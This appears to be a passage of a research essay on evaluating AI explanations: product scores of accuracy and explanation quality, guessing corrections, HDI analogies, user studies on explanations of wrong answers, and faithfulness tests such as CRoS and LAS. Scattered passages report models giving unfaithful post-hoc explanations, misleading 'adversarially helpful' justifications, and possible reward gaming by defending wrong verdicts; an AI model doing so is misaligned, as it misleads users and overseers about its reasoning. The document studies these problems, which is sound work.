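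The tipping point is almost exactly the middle of the rating scale, halfway between "weak no" and "weak yes". That is a reasonable place to put the zero, because raters can give about half marks to an explanation with no content. In one of the benchmark's printed examples, two systems justified the claim that a wine glass contained champagne by repeating that a wine glass is a wine glass, and raters gave these explanations 0.44 and 0.67. Two examples are weak evidence about the scale as a whole, though.

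Some explanations also earn credit without drawing on the image. Kayser and colleagues note that many of the human-written explanations in VQA-X can be guessed from the answer. If the answer is "surfing", then "she is riding a wave on a surfboard" is a safe guess. RVT's only input from the image is a list of detected objects, and Kayser and colleagues attribute its good ratings to its language model's ability to write convincing explanations. But raters marked fewer of its explanations as untrue to the image (20.4%) than of PJ-X's (25.0%).

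One could set the zero at the score of a system that explains without seeing the image, as one corrects a test for guessing. Nobody has human ratings for such a system on these datasets, but RVT's 67.1 suggests that the zero for VQA-X might be well above 0.5. It would be odd if this correction moved RVT, which uses the image so little, ahead of PJ-X.

A higher zero also has a drawback, because explanations rated below it get negative values, so a right answer with a very poor explanation scores worse than a wrong answer. An evaluator who thinks misleading explanations do harm might accept this. Counting those explanations as 0 would avoid it, but that requires the individual ratings and changes the tipping point.

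The top of the scale is not fixed either. Plüster and colleagues asked the same question as Kayser and colleagues, with the same four options, but recruited different workers. The human-written explanations scored 87.6 on VCR in their study and 77.3 in *e-ViL*. This affects comparisons between the studies:

| System, on VCR | S_T | S_E | Human-written explanations, same study | S_E as a share of the human score | S_T × S_E | S_T × that share |
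|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-UG | 69.8 | 65.1 | 77.3 | 84.2% | 45.4 | 58.8 |
| OFA-X, trained on VCR alone | 71.2 | 68.9 | 87.6 | 78.7% | 49.1 | 56.0 |

OFA-X has the higher explanation score and the higher product, but e-UG came closer to the human standard in its own study and leads when scores are divided by that standard. This does not prove that e-UG explains better, because the samples of questions also differed. But OFA-X's lead of almost four points on the raw product is weak evidence that it is the better system.

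### The credit that guessing earns

Accuracy also has a misleading zero point, since a system with no skill at the task can score well above zero. Random guessing gets 25% on VCR, and always answering "contradiction" would get 38.8% on e-SNLI-VE.

Multiplying by explanation quality does not remove the credit a system gets for guessing. Many systems choose an answer first and then explain it, so the explanation can be good even if the answer was a guess. If a system picked its VCR answers at random and explained the right ones as well as e-UG does, its product would be 0.25 × 65.1 = 16.3, compared with 20.6 for PJ-X, which does not answer at random.

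The usual correction replaces S_T with (S_T − g) / (1 − g), where g is the accuracy of guessing. Guessing then scores 0 and perfect accuracy still scores 1. On VCR, this doesn't change the ranking of the four *e-ViL* systems, but e-UG's product rises from about two times PJ-X's to about four times.

The correction widens the more accurate OFA-X version's lead over the other version from about one point to more than four (42.4 against 38.1). Raising the zero of the *quality* scale has the opposite effect, and any zero above about 0.12 puts the version with better explanations ahead. Both adjustments are defensible, so the raw product is not enough to decide which version is better.

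After correcting for guessing, the product is also no longer the average of c_i × e_i over the questions. It equals (S_O − g × S_E) / (1 − g), which depends on S_E as well as S_O, and S_E has a bias that S_O does not have.

### Why a weak system's explanations can look better

S_E compares systems on different questions, and the easy questions that a weak system gets right are probably also easier to explain.

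In a hypothetical test of 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, two systems explain equally well, so the explanations of both would score 0.8 on easy questions and 0.4 on hard ones. The weak system answers only the easy questions correctly, while the strong one answers all 100 correctly.

| System | S_T | S_E | S_O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: right on the 50 easy questions | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Strong: right on all 100 questions | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

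On S_E alone, the weak system seems to explain much better, although the two are equally good at explaining. A developer who turned the weak system into the strong one would see its explanation score fall by 0.2.

S_O does not have this problem, because each additional right answer adds its own e_i, which is never negative. The hard questions add 50 × 0.4 / 100 = 0.2 to the strong system's product, which is the difference in the table. Rating a random sample of the right answers does not introduce the bias either, because the sample represents the answers that S_T counts.

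This effect might explain RVT's lead over PJ-X in explanation quality on VQA-X, since RVT was the least accurate system there. If RVT had answered another 7.8 questions in 100 correctly, it would have matched PJ-X's accuracy. Its S_E would then have fallen below PJ-X's if its explanations for those extra questions averaged less than 0.504. That is well below RVT's average of 0.671, but possible if the extra questions were hard. The tipping point for the zero is also 0.504, because the equation is the same.

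The same pattern appears faintly on e-SNLI-VE. PJ-X was the least accurate system, yet its explanations scored 59.6, slightly above RVT's 59.4 and FME's 58.5. Differences that small could be due to chance. On VCR, by contrast, explanation scores rise with accuracy. A direct check would compare two systems' ratings only on questions that both had answered correctly. Kayser and colleagues had good reasons not to base their main score on such a set, but the comparison would be a useful supplement for judging which system *explains* better.

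### Filtered, unfiltered and scaled scores

Research on explaining answers to questions about images distinguishes three ways to average explanation scores. A *filtered* score averages the scores for right answers only, as S_E does. An *unfiltered* score averages them for all answers. The product score is also called a *scaled* score. It multiplies each explanation's score by the credit for its answer, so that explanations of wrong answers count as 0, and then averages over all questions.

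Plüster and colleagues report all three for automatic measures, partly because earlier papers had mixed them up. They mention one paper that describes the scaled method but, as far as they can tell, presents filtered results.

The paper's own scaled figures don't quite fit the definition either. On VCR, the OFA-X version with an accuracy of 71.2% had a filtered BERTScore of 79.8 and an unfiltered one of 72.4. Scoring explanations of wrong answers as 0 should give 0.712 × 79.8 = 56.8. The published scaled score is 51.6, which is 0.712 × 72.4, or accuracy times the *unfiltered* average. The figures for e-SNLI-VE follow the same pattern. So a wrong answer with a low-scoring explanation lowers the published score twice, through accuracy and through the average.

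The difference of about five points on VCR is large because explanations of wrong answers scored much lower there. Their average works out to about 54, compared with 79.8 for explanations of right answers. On e-SNLI-VE, the filtered and unfiltered averages differ by only 0.3 points, so the choice between them hardly matters.

### How errors in the two factors combine

Both factors are estimates. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the product is approximately

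√[(S_E × error in S_T)² + (S_T × error in S_E)²]

The errors are squared before they are added, so the larger one accounts for most of the total. For e-UG on VQA-X, accuracy was measured on about 2,000 questions and has a standard error of about 0.9 points, which contributes 0.6 points to the product's error. The much smaller sample of rated explanations could contribute up to 2.5 points, making the combined error at most about 2.6 points. Rating more explanations would reduce that error much more than testing accuracy on more questions would.

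RVT's 1.7-point lead over PJ-X in explanation quality could easily be due to chance. PJ-X's 3.9-point lead in the product is more reliable, because most of it comes from accuracy, but it is still not certain. The gap of about one point between the two versions of OFA-X is too small to interpret.

A weak factor makes the product less reliable in percentage terms. If explanation quality is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.02, the product's standard error is at least 20% of its value, even with a perfect measurement of accuracy. Raising accuracy from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the product by only 12.5%, from 0.08 to 0.09, which could easily go unnoticed.

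### The Human Development Index

Economists have argued about the same arithmetic in the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes. The HDI combines life expectancy, schooling and income per person for each country. The UNDP converts each to a scale from 0 to 1, using a fixed minimum and maximum, and uses the logarithm of income so that an extra dollar counts for less in a rich country. Until 2010 the HDI was the arithmetic mean of the three numbers. Since then it has been their geometric mean, the cube root of their product.

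The geometric mean of accuracy and quality is the square root of S_T × S_E, so it ranks systems exactly as the product does, with the same trade-offs between the two factors. The arguments about the HDI therefore largely apply to the product too.

UNDP made the change because an arithmetic mean lets a country offset a loss in one area with a fixed gain in another, however bad the first has become. Rodríguez, UNDP's head of research on the index, defended the new formula in *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*. He argued that a country should care more about improving health after an HIV epidemic than it did before. Under the old formula, a gain in health counted the same regardless of how bad health already was.

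Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's HDI unchanged under the new formula if life expectancy fell by one year. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, it was $0.51 a year, so a policy that raised income by 52 cents per person and shortened lives by a year would have raised the country's HDI. In the richest countries, it was about $9,000. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, although average income differed by a factor of only 460.

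The corresponding exchange rate for the product score is S_T / S_E, the number of points of accuracy that make up for losing one point of quality. For a system with accuracy 0.9, it is 1.8 if quality is 0.5 and 18 if quality is 0.05.

Zimbabwe's result was extreme because its income was close to the bottom of the scale. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) gives its income as $176 per person, when the minimum was $163. Its income score was therefore about 0.01, and its other scores were multiplied by that. Anand quotes Ravallion's calculation that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to reach the HDI of the next-lowest country.

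Lowering the minimum to $100 in the same prices would have raised Zimbabwe's income score to about 0.08 and nearly doubled its HDI, from 0.14 to about 0.27. An arithmetic mean is much less sensitive to such a change.

Anand also shows that a zero in one area makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other scores are. If a country scores 0.5 for life expectancy, 0.4 for schooling and 0 for income, its geometric mean is 0. Raising the life expectancy score to 0.8 leaves the geometric mean at 0, while the arithmetic mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4. UNDP had said that the new method would stop changes in any area from going unnoticed, but here it doesn't register the improvement in life expectancy. Likewise, if every explanation is worthless, the product score stays at zero however much accuracy improves.

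In response to criticism of the trade-offs, Rodríguez said that the HDI measures people's capabilities, meaning their ability to pursue lives they value, and does not put a price on life. On this view, Zimbabwe's low figure means only that a little extra income greatly expands capabilities where people have almost none. He added that the new formula had lowered Africa's average HDI only from 64.1% to 62.3% of the world average.

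Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that the defence was inconsistent, because UNDP had changed the formula out of dislike for the old trade-offs and so could not dismiss questions about the new ones. He also noted that other formulas give more weight to gains in areas where a country is doing badly, without these extreme results, and recommended one by the economist Satya Chakravarty. Zambrano (2017), in *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs but that the HDI produces more sensible rankings.

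Anand would go back to the arithmetic mean, mainly for an ethical reason. He thinks an extra year of life should count equally in every country, but under the geometric mean it counts for less where people are poor or have little schooling. This objection is much weaker against the product score, because an answer and its explanation belong to the same output and the value of one can reasonably depend on the other. The product of their scores also has a direct meaning for each question, unlike the product of a country's income and life expectancy.

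Ravallion's criticism applies better here. Anyone who publishes a product score has chosen an exchange rate between accuracy and explanation quality, and should be able to defend it at the values that real systems reach. They should also be able to defend where they set zero on each scale. UNDP still uses the geometric mean, and its *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give a reason for each minimum, the value scored as zero. For example, the minimum life expectancy is 20 years because no country's fell below that in the twentieth century. For explanation quality, the equivalent would be to have people rate deliberately empty explanations and publish the result next to the scores.

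## Whether an explanation of a wrong answer is worth nothing

A product score gives a system no credit for explaining a wrong answer. *e-ViL* justifies this by assuming, as a simplification, that every such explanation is false. There is a good argument for that assumption, but an explanation can also change what people do with a wrong answer, for better or worse, and a fixed score of zero does not measure either effect.

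### The case for zero

A sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, so its conclusion must be true. Every explanation of a wrong answer therefore contains a false statement or a gap in the reasoning. In the Ghanzi example, D misstates the area of the Kalahari, while C reasons from the area of Botswana, which is not what the question asked. If explanation quality means how well an explanation justifies the answer, neither explanation deserves credit.

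The rule also protects the score when raters cannot recognise a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people rated from 1 to 7 how well responses to difficult factual questions justified their answers. When the responses included an explanation but no links to sources, the average rating was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. A score that included all those ratings would reward explanations of wrong answers about as much as explanations of right ones.

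The raters in *e-ViL* are harder to fool because a rating counts only if the rater has first answered the question correctly. LLM judges often work without that check. Cai and colleagues found that, on average, ordinary plausible explanations misled their 14 judges about as much as arguments designed to persuade.

The argument from soundness assumes that the answer key is right. In *e-ViL*, three of the researchers labelled the same 100 examples from the e-SNLI-VE dataset, and all three agreed on only 54. Some answers that the key marks as wrong are probably defensible, and so are their explanations.

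### Why zero can be too low or too high

C's explanation reveals the mistake in its answer, so a careful reader can reject an answer they might otherwise have accepted. That makes the explanation useful, so a score of zero is too low. Schuff and colleagues made a similar objection to HotpotQA's joint F1, which penalizes good explanations of wrong answers.

Developers can also learn from such explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, points out that a model can be wrong and still explain faithfully how it got there. If C is faithful, it shows a developer that the system confused a desert with a country, which is more useful for debugging than the number alone.

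D has the opposite effect. It supplies a false fact that makes the wrong answer look well supported, so a reader who would have doubted the number alone may accept it. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites the term "adversarial helpfulness" for this. If D leads people into error, its explanation should score below zero.

Multiplying the two scores gives C and D the same credit as a wrong answer with no explanation. How much this matters depends on how often explanations change people's minds about wrong answers, and in which direction.

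### Experiments with right and wrong answers

Two earlier studies found that explanations can make people more likely to follow bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), by Bansal and colleagues, about 100 people per condition classified beer or book reviews, or answered law-school admission questions. An AI system gave them a recommendation and a confidence score. Adding an explanation did not improve their overall accuracy, which on the beer reviews was 88% with explanations and 89% without. People did better with an explanation when the recommendation was right, but worse on the beer reviews and the law questions when it was wrong.

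*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge whether claims were true, with 16 people in each of five conditions. Some read an explanation by ChatGPT, some read passages from Wikipedia, and some had no help.

| Help given | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
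| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT explanation | 87% | 35% |

The last figure is worse than guessing. However, the explanation included ChatGPT's verdict, and no group saw the verdict alone, so the experiment cannot separate the harm done by a wrong answer from the harm done by its explanation.

Three newer studies can separate them, because they compare an explained answer with an unexplained one:

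- **Factual questions.** Kim and colleagues gave each participant eight questions with two possible answers. They chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. The AI system was wrong on four of the eight, and participants did not know how accurate it was.
- **Science problems.** Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited 125 high-school graduates and put 25 in each of five groups. Participants judged eight answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.
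- **Fact-checking.** Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents on which the verdict was based.

The table shows how often participants accepted the system's answer, in percent.

| Study and type of explanation | Right answers: unexplained | Right answers: explained | Wrong answers: unexplained | Wrong answers: explained |
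|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, no links to sources | 67.2 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| Kim and colleagues, with links to sources | 73.4 | 79.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 |
| Palod and colleagues, argument for the answer | 60.4 | 74.0 | 54.2 | 58.0 |
| Palod and colleagues, reasoning trace | 60.4 | 75.0 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Palod and colleagues, arguments for and against | 60.4 | 67.7 | 54.2 | 46.9 |
| Warren and colleagues, reasons for the verdict | 72.8 | 76.1 | 35.5 | 39.5 |
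| Warren and colleagues, reasons for uncertainty | 72.8 | 71.4 | 35.5 | 32.1 |

Four of the rows test ordinary explanations that argue for the answer. In all four, people accepted wrong answers about 4 to 9 percentage points more often when they saw an explanation, and they also accepted right answers more often. The effect is modest, and the smaller studies could not establish it alone. Palod and colleagues had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, so a difference between two groups has a standard error of roughly 7 points. Warren and colleagues found no significant effect of explanation type on how often people followed the system. They suggest that access to the documents protected their participants, 64% of whom opened both documents for every claim.

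Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments both increase acceptance of an answer, whether or not it is right. Their figures support this only for one-sided arguments. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points but did not change acceptance of wrong ones.

Their participants' ratings are more worrying for anyone who plans to score explanations. When people rated a trace as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they rated the trace as unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. People did not receive "helpful" and "unhelpful" traces at random, so the rating may not have caused the difference. But a high rating did not indicate that the explanation had helped people spot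 mistakes.

### Explanations that expose mistakes

Some explanations help people reject wrong answers. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the system answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Like C, this explanation gives a careful reader enough information to reject the answer.

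People agreed with wrong answers about 73% of the time when they saw no explanation, 83.3% when the explanation did not contradict itself, and 69.7% when it visibly did. Agreement was therefore only about three points lower with a self-contradictory explanation than with none. The contradictions occurred on three particular questions, which may have differed from the others in difficulty.

Presenting both sides looks more promising. In the table above, arguments for and against were the only type of explanation that led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, although both differences are small for groups of 25. Si and colleagues also found that showing both sides reduced reliance on wrong explanations, but people who saw both sides did no better overall than those who read the Wikipedia passages.

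Ordinary one-sided explanations can help too, if the reader can check the reasoning. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten law-school admission questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5 that were wrong four times in ten. When ChatGPT-5 was wrong, people who saw only its answer chose the right one 27.5% of the time. With its explanations, this rose to 47.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. The paper gives identical test statistics for both results, which looks like a copying error, so the improvement on questions ChatGPT-5 got wrong is less certain than the gain in overall accuracy.

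The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles. Among 100 participants, those who saw a language model's explanations had the lowest recovery rate of any group with AI help, 16.2%, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. In a smaller experiment, 27 people saw the AI system's answer before the explanation. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

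The difference is probably because readers can test a verbal argument by reading it closely, but have to check a description of a visual pattern against the picture. An explanation of a wrong answer may therefore be useful on one task and harmful on another, even if the same kind of model writes both explanations.

### What the four outputs are worth to a user

A simple calculation shows what is left out when an explanation of a wrong answer scores zero. Suppose a user gains 1 point by accepting a right answer and loses L points by accepting a wrong one. Rejecting an answer scores 0 because it leaves the user where they started.

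Suppose also that 60% of users would accept either Ghanzi answer if it came without an explanation. A and D look equally convincing, so each raises acceptance to 90%. B's irrelevant explanation makes some users suspicious and lowers acceptance to 50%. C exposes its mistake to most users and lowers acceptance to 20%. These percentages are invented so that the outputs can be compared.

| Output | Users who accept it | Worth of the output, L = 1 | Added by the explanation, L = 1 | Worth of the output, L = 10 | Added by the explanation, L = 10 | Credit under the product |
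|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.9 | +0.3 | 0.9 | +0.3 | 1 |
| B | 50% | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 1/3 |
| C | 20% | −0.2 | +0.4 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| D | 90% | −0.9 | −0.3 | −9 | −3 | 0 |

The worth of an output is the share of users who accept it, multiplied by 1 if the answer is right and by −L if it is wrong. The explanation adds the worth of the output minus the worth of the same answer without an explanation. For C, when L is 1, the answer is worth −0.2 with the explanation and would be worth −0.6 without it, so the explanation adds 0.4.

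C's explanation is worth more than A's, even when an accepted error does no more harm than a right answer does good, because it prevents more bad decisions than A's explanation creates good ones. When an accepted error does ten times as much harm, the gap between C and D is 7 points, far larger than any difference between A and B. Multiplying accuracy by explanation quality doesn't capture that gap and ranks only A and B.

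Both objections to zero are right about the explanation, but as a score for the whole output, zero is too high for both C and D. Under these assumptions, a wrong output is worth at most zero, and exactly zero only if every user rejects it. Multiplying accuracy by explanation quality therefore scores every wrong answer as if its explanation had exposed the mistake to every user.

This changes if rejecting a wrong answer has value in itself, for example because it prompts the user to find the right one. C would then have positive value overall if each rejection were worth more than a quarter of L, because four users reject it for every one who accepts it.

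### When zero is a fair value

Zero is a fair value for an explanation that does not change what anyone does. A programmer who runs all suggested code through a complete set of tests will reject faulty code however convincing the explanation is. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who said they already knew the answer to a problem judged 80.0% of the AI system's answers correctly without an explanation and 76.9% when they saw an argument for the answer. The groups were small, but the result suggests that people who can check an answer themselves have little need for an explanation.

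A score of zero is also fair on average if the helpful and harmful explanations cancel out. In the example, C's explanation lowers acceptance by 40 points and D's raises it by 30, so they cancel if three in seven explanations of wrong answers are like C's and the rest are like D's. The experiments give little reason to expect that balance, because ordinary explanations mostly raised acceptance of wrong answers, although the law-school questions were an exception.

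For everyone else, it depends on the stakes and on how often the system is wrong. The results of Kim and colleagues give a rough idea of the numbers. Without links to sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. Suppose those effects carried over to a system that is right 90% of the time, with users who look elsewhere when they reject an answer. Per question, the explanations would then produce:

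- a gain of 0.9 × 0.110 = 0.099 from right answers
- a loss of 0.1 × 0.046 × L = 0.0046L from wrong answers

In a pub quiz, where L might be 1, the loss is less than a twentieth of the gain, so an evaluator can safely ignore it. If an accepted error does 20 times as much harm as a right answer does good, the loss is 0.092 and nearly cancels the gain. For a system that is right 60% of the time, the explanations are harmful overall once L exceeds about 3.6.

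L can be large in medicine. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and the sources it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the system was sometimes wrong on questions that a physician had already answered correctly. In those cases, physicians kept their own answer 23 out of 25 times when they thought none of the sources supported the wrong answer, but only 8 out of 23 times when they thought at least one did.

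The researchers did not assign supportive-looking sources at random, and these sources may have been more common on questions where the physicians were already unsure. But a score that counts the quality of support only for right answers would miss the 15 cases in which a physician switched from a correct answer to a wrong one that appeared to have support.

### A reward that goes below zero

Correctness gates in training usually give no credit for an explanation of a wrong answer. *ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward that penalises a wrong answer more heavily if the model reasoned first. AdaGuard is a small language model that checks a user's message against a list of policies and returns a verdict of "violation" or "compliance" for each. It can write out its reasoning before giving the verdicts.

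The basic rule gives 1 for a right verdict, −0.5 for a wrong verdict without reasoning, and −1.0 for a wrong verdict after reasoning. Kazemi Rad and colleagues want to penalise a model more for confidently rationalising a wrong verdict than for a brief wrong guess.

Under this rule, reasoning has to remove a quarter of a model's errors to break even, whatever the starting error rate. For example, a model that is wrong on 20% of policies without reasoning earns an average reward of 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7. With reasoning, it needs an error rate of 15% to earn the same, since 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7.

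AdaGuard's main training runs use this basic rule only as a fallback. When the model chooses to reason about a policy, the training procedure also samples a verdict without reasoning and compares the two. The reward is −1.25 if reasoning turned a right verdict into a wrong one, −0.75 if both verdicts were wrong, and +1.5 if reasoning corrected a mistake.

An LLM judge also rates the reasoning. Poor reasoning can increase the penalty for a wrong verdict by up to 50%, but good reasoning never reduces it. Otherwise, the model could reduce the penalty by defending a wrong verdict well, the same way D would earn credit from a careless rater.

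The published results give little evidence about whether −1.0 and −0.5 were good choices. Kazemi Rad and colleagues compared four versions of the reward. In the two that used the basic rule throughout, the model was soon reasoning about nearly every policy, so the heavier penalty did not discourage reasoning. Another part of the reward probably outweighed that penalty. The model always earned a bonus of 1 for labelling a policy as hard and reasoning about it in full, while skipping the reasoning risked a penalty of 1.5 if a separate difficulty label disagreed.

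All four versions had F1 scores for the verdicts within two points of each other. None of them set the two penalties equal, so the experiment cannot show whether making the penalties different helped. It also cannot show whether people who read AdaGuard's reasoning would have been misled less often, because it measured only the verdicts.

By the end of training, in the cases where one version of the model chose to reason, reasoning changed a wrong unreasoned verdict to a right one about 23% of the time and a right one to a wrong one about 17% of the time. Reasoning helped more often than it hurt, but a fixed penalty of −1.0 is the same for the mistakes it caused as for those the model would have made anyway.

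## Right answers with explanations that do not show how they were reached

The case for multiplying depends on the explanation rating measuring the quality the evaluator wants. An evaluator who wants to know how the system reached its answer needs more than a rating of the explanation's text.

### Two systems with identical outputs

Suppose two systems return identical text for every question in the test, including output A, the right answer with the good explanation, for the Ghanzi question. The *reasoning system* found Ghanzi's location and the size of the Kalahari in the articles it was given and put them together. The *memorising system* had seen the Ghanzi question in training, recalled the number and wrote a justification afterwards.

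An evaluator calculates a score from the answer, the text of the explanation and perhaps a reference. These are the same for both systems, so both get the same c_i and e_i on each question, and the same value for any score calculated from them, apart from random variation between ratings. This is true whether the ratings come from people, text overlap or an LLM judge. The fault lies in e_i, so no change of formula can remove it, including adding or using a correctness gate instead of multiplying.

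*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku internally added 36 and 59. The model used a kind of lookup table for adding numbers of roughly that size, alongside a more exact calculation. When asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one. The answer is right and the method it described is sound, so a rater would have no reason to mark the explanation down.

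The wording of an explanation gives some clues about which parts mattered, but not enough. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had models resume their solutions to mathematics problems 50 times from each step and recorded how often they reached the original answer. In one solution, two steps expressing doubt about earlier work looked much alike, but one made no difference to the final answer, while the other raised the chance of reaching it from about 52% to about 94%.

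Language models that tried to pick out the important steps from the text beat a simple baseline but fell far short of what was achievable. A model trained for the task did fairly well on solutions with wrong answers but poorly on solutions with right ones, which are the only ones that count towards S_E. Du and colleagues also found that fewer solutions had any influential step in easier sets of problems. Since a system gets more of the easy questions right, S_E probably covers many explanations that had little influence on the answer.

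*e-ViL* also has no score for faithfulness, as Ambsdorf (2022) points out in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*. He adds that the module of e-UG that writes explanations can generate a rationale from the question and the chosen answer alone. Ambsdorf removed some of that module's inputs so that it had to rely more on what the answering module had computed. He then checked whether the same parts of the input mattered to both the answer and the explanation. On e-SNLI-VE, the match improved for the text but not for the image. On VQA-X, it did not improve as expected for either.

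### Changing the input or the reasoning

To tell the reasoning system from the memorising one, an evaluator has to change the source text and check whether the answer changes. If the evaluator edits the Kalahari article to give an area of 800,000 km², the reasoning system should change its answer, while the memorising system may well repeat the old one.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, run experiments of this kind on real user requests. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, the model claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, it made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently misled it. Each investigation of several such experiments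 costs about $1 to $2, compared with less than 40 cents per question for the human ratings in *e-ViL*.

Evaluators can also change the written reasoning without changing the question. *Early answering* cuts the reasoning off partway and makes the model answer at once. *Adding mistakes* inserts an error and lets the model continue. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) explains that early answering tests whether the model needs the reasoning, while adding mistakes tests whether wrong reasoning constrains what comes next.

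The results can mislead in both directions. Barez and colleagues note that an edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, so the answer might change for that reason alone. A model may also have several ways to reach the same answer, in which case removing the one it used does not change the answer.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, inserted the same answer-revealing sentence at different points in the reasoning and left everything else unchanged. A measure of how much the reasoning matters should hardly depend on where that sentence goes, but the early-answering score ranged from 0.25 to 0.68 and the adding-mistakes score from 0.36 to 0.54. The likely cause for early answering is that a sentence near the beginning remains after most cuts, while one near the end is removed by nearly all of them. A system's score could therefore rise or fall because of where it states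 its answer.

CRoS, their alternative, keeps every step but shuffles the order:

CRoS score = log-probability of the original answer after the original reasoning − its average log-probability after shuffled reasoning

A high CRoS score means that shuffling made the original answer much less likely. In the same experiment, the CRoS score ranged only from 0.07 to 0.12. Yu and colleagues conclude that CRoS is more stable, but they do not put the three measures on a common scale. The highest CRoS score was 1.7 times the lowest, compared with 1.5 times for adding mistakes and 2.7 for early answering. The experiment is good evidence against early answering, but a weak reason to prefer CRoS to adding mistakes.

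Shuffling also tests only whether the order matters. The two facts in output A support the answer in either order, so a system that used both could still score close to zero. CRoS leaves out reasoning with fewer than four steps, but a longer list of independent facts would have the same problem.

### Whether an explanation helps to predict the answer

Another approach is to measure *simulatability*, which is how well an observer can predict a system's answer with the help of its explanation. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed a version called LAS in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*.

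How accurately an observer predicts the answer after reading the explanation is not a good measure of explanation quality by itself. The observer might have guessed the answer from the question alone, or the explanation might just restate the answer, which Hase and colleagues call leakage. For example, "It is 900,000 km² because the area is 900,000 km²" lets any observer predict the answer but gives no reason for it. If restatements earned full credit, a system could get a perfect score without explaining anything.

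LAS is calculated in three steps:

1. The observer, usually another language model, predicts the system's answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together.
2. Each question gets a gain of 1 if the observer is right with both but wrong with the question alone, −1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise.
3. The evaluator divides the questions into those where the explanation alone gave the answer away and those where it did not. LAS is the average gain in each group, averaged over the two groups with equal weight.

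Suppose 90 of a system's 100 explanations leak the answer:

| Group | Questions | Observer right from question alone | Observer right with explanation too | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation leaks the answer | 90 | 54 | 90 | +0.40 |
| Explanation does not leak it | 10 | 6 | 4 | −0.20 |

The explanations raise the observer's accuracy by 34 points over all 100 questions, but LAS is only (0.40 − 0.20) / 2 = 0.10 because the explanations that do not give the answer away mislead the observer more often than they help.

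Hase and colleagues do not treat leakage as a fault, since a good explanation often makes the answer obvious. They estimate that human-written explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another, so the leaking group would dominate the result without equal weights. Equal weighting only partly corrects for leakage. An explanation that just restates the answer still produces a gain whenever the question alone was not enough to predict it, and if every explanation leaked, the non-leaking group would be empty and LAS would be undefined.

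The adjustment can matter a lot. Hase and colleagues compared several systems that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The observer was almost equally accurate with the explanations from two of them (93.7% and 93.9%), but the two systems' LAS scores were −15.8 and 0.6 points.

Crowdworkers also rated the explanations from 1 to 5, but their ratings did not track LAS well. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone revealed the answer. An explanation score based on similar ratings may therefore partly reward explanations for making the answer obvious.

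LAS cannot distinguish the reasoning system from the memorising one either, because the observer sees the same questions, answers and explanations for both. To tell them apart, the observer has to predict how each system will respond to other inputs. An observer who believed the explanation in output A would expect both systems to answer 800,000 km² after the edit to the article, and would probably be wrong about the memorising system.

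Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models in this way on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients whose records differ in one or two details. An observer saw a model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without the explanation. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

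gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

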